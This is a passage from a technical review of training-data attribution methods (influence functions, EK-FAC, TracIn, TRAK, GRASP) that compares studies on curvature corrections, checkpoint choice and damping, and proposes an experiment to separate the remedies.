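| EK-FAC | 81.26 | 68.85 | 61.65 |
| Squared gradient length, final model | 82.45 | 69.36 | 62.14 |
| Plain product, averaged over training | 80.07 | 68.66 | 60.78 |

The curvature corrections gave no consistent benefit. With the ResNet-34, the plain product did better than LiSSA on three datasets and worse on two. Squared gradient length, which ignores the validation set, did better than any of the products on all three networks. Normalising the gradients would have removed the information about their length.

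This test is easier to do well on than the LDS. Because 40% of the labels in the noisiest dataset are wrong, many different selections of 5% would improve the network. Yang and colleagues argue only that the plain product reliably indicates whether an example helps or harms. The LDS also requires the relative sizes of the effects on each test example, and errors in the curvature matter more for these.

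Their comparison with GEX does not test finite changes in the loss, because their version of GEX averages gradient products over the further-trained models. They also propose averaging the plain product over five copies of the network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. This gave the best ResNet-34 result, 82.93%. But dropout rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 gave identical accuracies and standard deviations on four datasets, which suggests that the dropout setting did not work as intended.

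### The choice of checkpoint

Averaging the plain product over training did worst in the table above, and with the ResNet-34 it did worse than removing nothing. Yang and colleagues argue that early checkpoints are misleading because an example's influence changes during training, and conflicting values cancel when added. Yet Ye and colleagues detected wrong labels best before the network had fitted them.

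The two results are compatible if gradient products at different checkpoints measure different effects. Early in training, prediction errors are larger, so the gradients are larger too. A gradient product at that stage estimates how one more step on the training example would change the model's loss at that point, but later training can erase the change. In a direction with curvature h, each later step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies an earlier shift by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, after 50 steps only about 0.5% of the shift is left if h = 1, compared with 99.5% if h = 0.001. The gradient product at the early checkpoint counts both shifts in full.

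Deleting an example also removes its contribution to every later step. So the mislabelled deer's early gradient is a good sign that its label is unusual, but a poor estimate of what the finished network would predict without it.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, treat the training epoch used to compute the scores as a hidden setting. They measured the LDS with 50 retrained models for several attribution methods. Epoch 5 was the best choice for a simple network on MNIST but a poor one for a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR images. They leave open why later epochs sometimes gave a lower LDS.

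Damping may be part of the answer. The study generally varied one or two settings and kept the others at their defaults, and a fixed damping constant affects the ranking more as training continues. In the same study, raising the constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of one influence function.

They also propose a way to choose the damping constant without retraining. Let F be the average outer product of the training gradients, which stands in for the Hessian, and let f′ be the gradient of the test output. For k = 1, 2 and 3, define

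tₖ = f′ᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵏ F f′

and choose the λ for which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over some test examples, is closest to 0.5. The ratio approaches 1 when λ is much larger than all the curvatures in F. If every training gradient shrinks by a factor of 10, F shrinks by a factor of 100, and so does the λ that this rule selects. Applying the rule separately at each epoch would therefore show how much of the fall in LDS comes from fixed damping.

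The influence itself also changes during language-model pretraining. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong trained a model with 1 billion parameters on C4. At several points in training, they measured influence directly by taking one training step on a held-out passage and recording the change in loss on LAMBADA, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The table gives the correlations between the scores from different stages.

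| Training steps | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.413 | 0.505 | 0.317 |
| 20,000 | – | 0.522 | 0.389 |
| 30,000 | – | – | 0.623 |

The scores do not depend on a linear approximation, so its errors cannot explain the differences. Noise might explain some of them, since the scores at 10,000 steps agree better with those at 30,000 than with those at 20,000. If repeated measurements at one stage correlated at only 0.7, for instance, an observed correlation of 0.623 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.89. Measuring the same passages against a second sample of test text would help separate noise from real change.

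Yu and colleagues use these measurements to train a small model that predicts influence, then use it to choose new training data every 10,000 steps. A 410-million-parameter model trained on this data averaged 45.8% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with 44.5% for random data and 44.6% for data chosen by LESS, which uses gradient cosines. We can't tell from this comparison which checkpoint to use, because LESS also measures influence differently.

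The final checkpoint is less useful when a passage contains something the model learned early in training. Chang and colleagues found that fewer of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact when its two entities appeared together in at least 10,000 C4 passages. They suggest that the model learned these facts early, so their gradients had faded by the end of training.

The low-loss penalty can persist inside a passage even when the score is a cosine, because normalising the passage's gradient scales every token's contribution equally. Suppose 100 tokens have gradients of length 0.5 in unrelated directions, and the token that completes the fact has a gradient of length 0.005. The whole gradient has a length of about 5, so after normalisation the fact contributes a component of length about 0.001. At an earlier checkpoint, where the fact token's gradient might also have had length 0.5, it would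 contribute about 0.1.

### The properties of top-ranked examples

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to find the data from which a model learned something specific. They trained two GPT-2-type models, one with and one without the training sentences that had a given property. They kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

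The properties were four grammatical patterns and a set of facts. One pattern is the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. With 5.6 billion training tokens, accuracy on this pattern was 86%, and it fell by 32 percentage points when the relevant sentences were missing from the training data. For each test sentence, a training sentence's score was its influence on the correct version minus its influence on an incorrect one, which removes effects common to both.

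Even the best method's success varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the right property, but for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", at most 30% did. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, found the reflexives perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35% with one training corpus and 26% with Wikipedia.

All three influence scores in this study are cosines, so the study again tests whether correcting for curvature helps after normalisation. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim, the cosine without a curvature correction, was consistently the weakest. This agrees with Chang and colleagues and makes it unlikely that normalisation can replace the curvature correction in language models.

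Of the sentences K-FAC ranked in the top ten for Wikipedia facts, 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to normalisation, which gives a single mention of a name more weight when there is little other text.

The factual results are less certain than the grammatical ones. On the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 103 facts. Yet 261 facts went from right to wrong, so about 158 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of competing answers. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain the gains, and the study used only one seed. Some of the 261 facts may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the missing sentences.

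A sentence can also affect a prediction without having the expected property. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, a training step on Wikipedia sentences that state the fact raised the probability of the answer by 0.52%, while a step on the sentences TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but a step on its choices raised the probability by only 0.41%. A remedy can therefore improve search accuracy without improving influence, or the reverse.

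### Predicting the value of whole subsets

Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, retrained a language model with 50 million parameters on subsets of a web collection with 10 billion tokens. Their score adds up the relevance of each example in a subset and includes terms for how the examples overlap. In its ideal form, the predicted benefit of a subset is

Σᵢ aᵢ − λ‖Σᵢ φᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the relevance of example i to the test task. The short vector φᵢ summarises the model's internal state and prediction errors on that example. Expanding the square gives a penalty for every pair of similar examples, much like the double sum in Influence Distillation.

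GRASP averaged an LDS of 0.361 on five question-answering and reasoning tests, compared with 0.174 for TracIn and 0.118 for TRAK. This version of TracIn used cosines at five checkpoints, so it was close to GAS. It also used only 128 random dimensions and a small part of the network. A Gaussian projection of that size typically adds an error of about 0.09 to a cosine, which is a serious problem when most cosines are small.

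Min and colleagues also tested GRASP with some of its terms removed.

| Version | Average LDS |
|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.086 |
| Relevance plus each example's squared length ‖φᵢ‖² | 0.187 |
| Similarities between pairs only | 0.246 |
| Pair similarities randomly reassigned | 0.237 |
| Full GRASP | 0.360 |

The relevance scores on their own did worse than TracIn. Adding the squared lengths, which partly reflect how badly the model predicts each example, more than doubled the LDS. The pair similarities do not depend on the test task, yet they predicted the outcomes better than relevance did. Much of the LDS must therefore come from differences in the general quality of the subsets, which does little to help someone trace a single prediction.

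GRASP's advantage over its relevance scores alone depended on how much data the subsets left out, as the second-order view predicts. On science questions, with 20% of the data kept, the correlation was −0.292 for relevance alone and 0.516 for GRASP. With 99% kept, it was 0.210 for both. Part of the gain may come from tuning, however, because Min and colleagues chose the weights of GRASP's terms using retraining results from development tasks. TracIn and TRAK did not have this advantage.

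To check for training noise, they retrained 30 of the subsets for the science questions with three random seeds. GRASP's correlation was 0.414, with a standard deviation of 0.046 across seeds. TRAK, the best competitor, had a correlation of 0.235 ± 0.041. Noise between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. These standard deviations don't include the uncertainty from the choice of subsets. For scale, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists of 30 numbers has a standard deviation of 0.19. The results also lack a noise ceiling like Traceprop's.

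In another comparison, TRAK had an LDS of 0.242 with five checkpoints and 0.056 with one on the same questions. This seems to favour using several checkpoints, but the poor result with one could be a damping problem. The single-checkpoint version used 512 random dimensions instead of 128, and in a separate test TRAK got worse as the number of dimensions rose. The hyperparameter study by Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when the damping was too weak, but more dimensions helped once they had tuned the damping.

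### An experiment that would separate the remedies

In the table below, only Chang and colleagues change gradient size and nothing else, and they do so without retraining.

| Comparison | What differs between the scores | How the researchers tested them |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, product against cosine | Gradient size | One further training step |
| Chang and colleagues, cosine with and without R | Curvature, with size removed | One further training step |
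| Sindlinger and colleagues | Curvature, with size removed | Properties of the top ten sentences |
| Wang and colleagues, ASTRA against EK-FAC | Accuracy of the inverse Hessian, with size kept | Retraining on random halves |
| Yang and colleagues | Curvature or checkpoints, with size kept | Retraining after removing 5% |
| Min and colleagues, GRASP against TracIn | Features, layers, interactions and tuning | Retraining on subsets |

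A better experiment would vary size, curvature and linearisation separately, using the same trained models, checkpoints and retraining outcomes throughout. The random parameter shifts behind GEX offer a way to do this. Draw small shifts with covariance M, and let ΔL and ΔL′ be the resulting changes in the losses on the training and test examples. Each combination of size and linearisation then has its own score:

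| Losses | Size kept | Size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | g′ᵀMg | g′ᵀMg / √(gᵀMg) |
| Measured | Cov(ΔL′, ΔL) | Cov(ΔL′, ΔL) / SD(ΔL) |

The scores leave out curvature when M is the identity matrix and include it when M is the damped inverse Hessian. These two choices of M give eight scores per checkpoint. The upper right-hand score is the plain product divided by the length of the training gradient when M is the identity matrix, and the second version of RelatIF when M is the inverse Hessian. As the shifts get smaller, the two rows agree up to a constant factor, so any difference in their rankings at larger shifts comes from the curved shape of the losses.

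If the low-loss penalty is the main problem, removing size should raise the LDS with any matrix. If an accurate inverse Hessian already corrects most of that penalty, removing size should help much less when that matrix is used. If linearisation is the main problem, the measured scores should have a higher LDS with or without size. Researchers would need to retune the damping at each checkpoint, or its growing effect could be mistaken for a loss of signal.

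The same retraining runs could be used to test every score. For example, training with ten seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data would take 1,000 runs, regardless of how many scores and checkpoints are compared. These runs would also provide a noise ceiling. Single deletions and removals of similar examples would need additional runs, because we can learn little about near-copies from random halves. The measured scores would be the hardest part, since estimating a weak correlation between two losses can take tens of thousands of shifts. It would therefore make sense to start with a small network.
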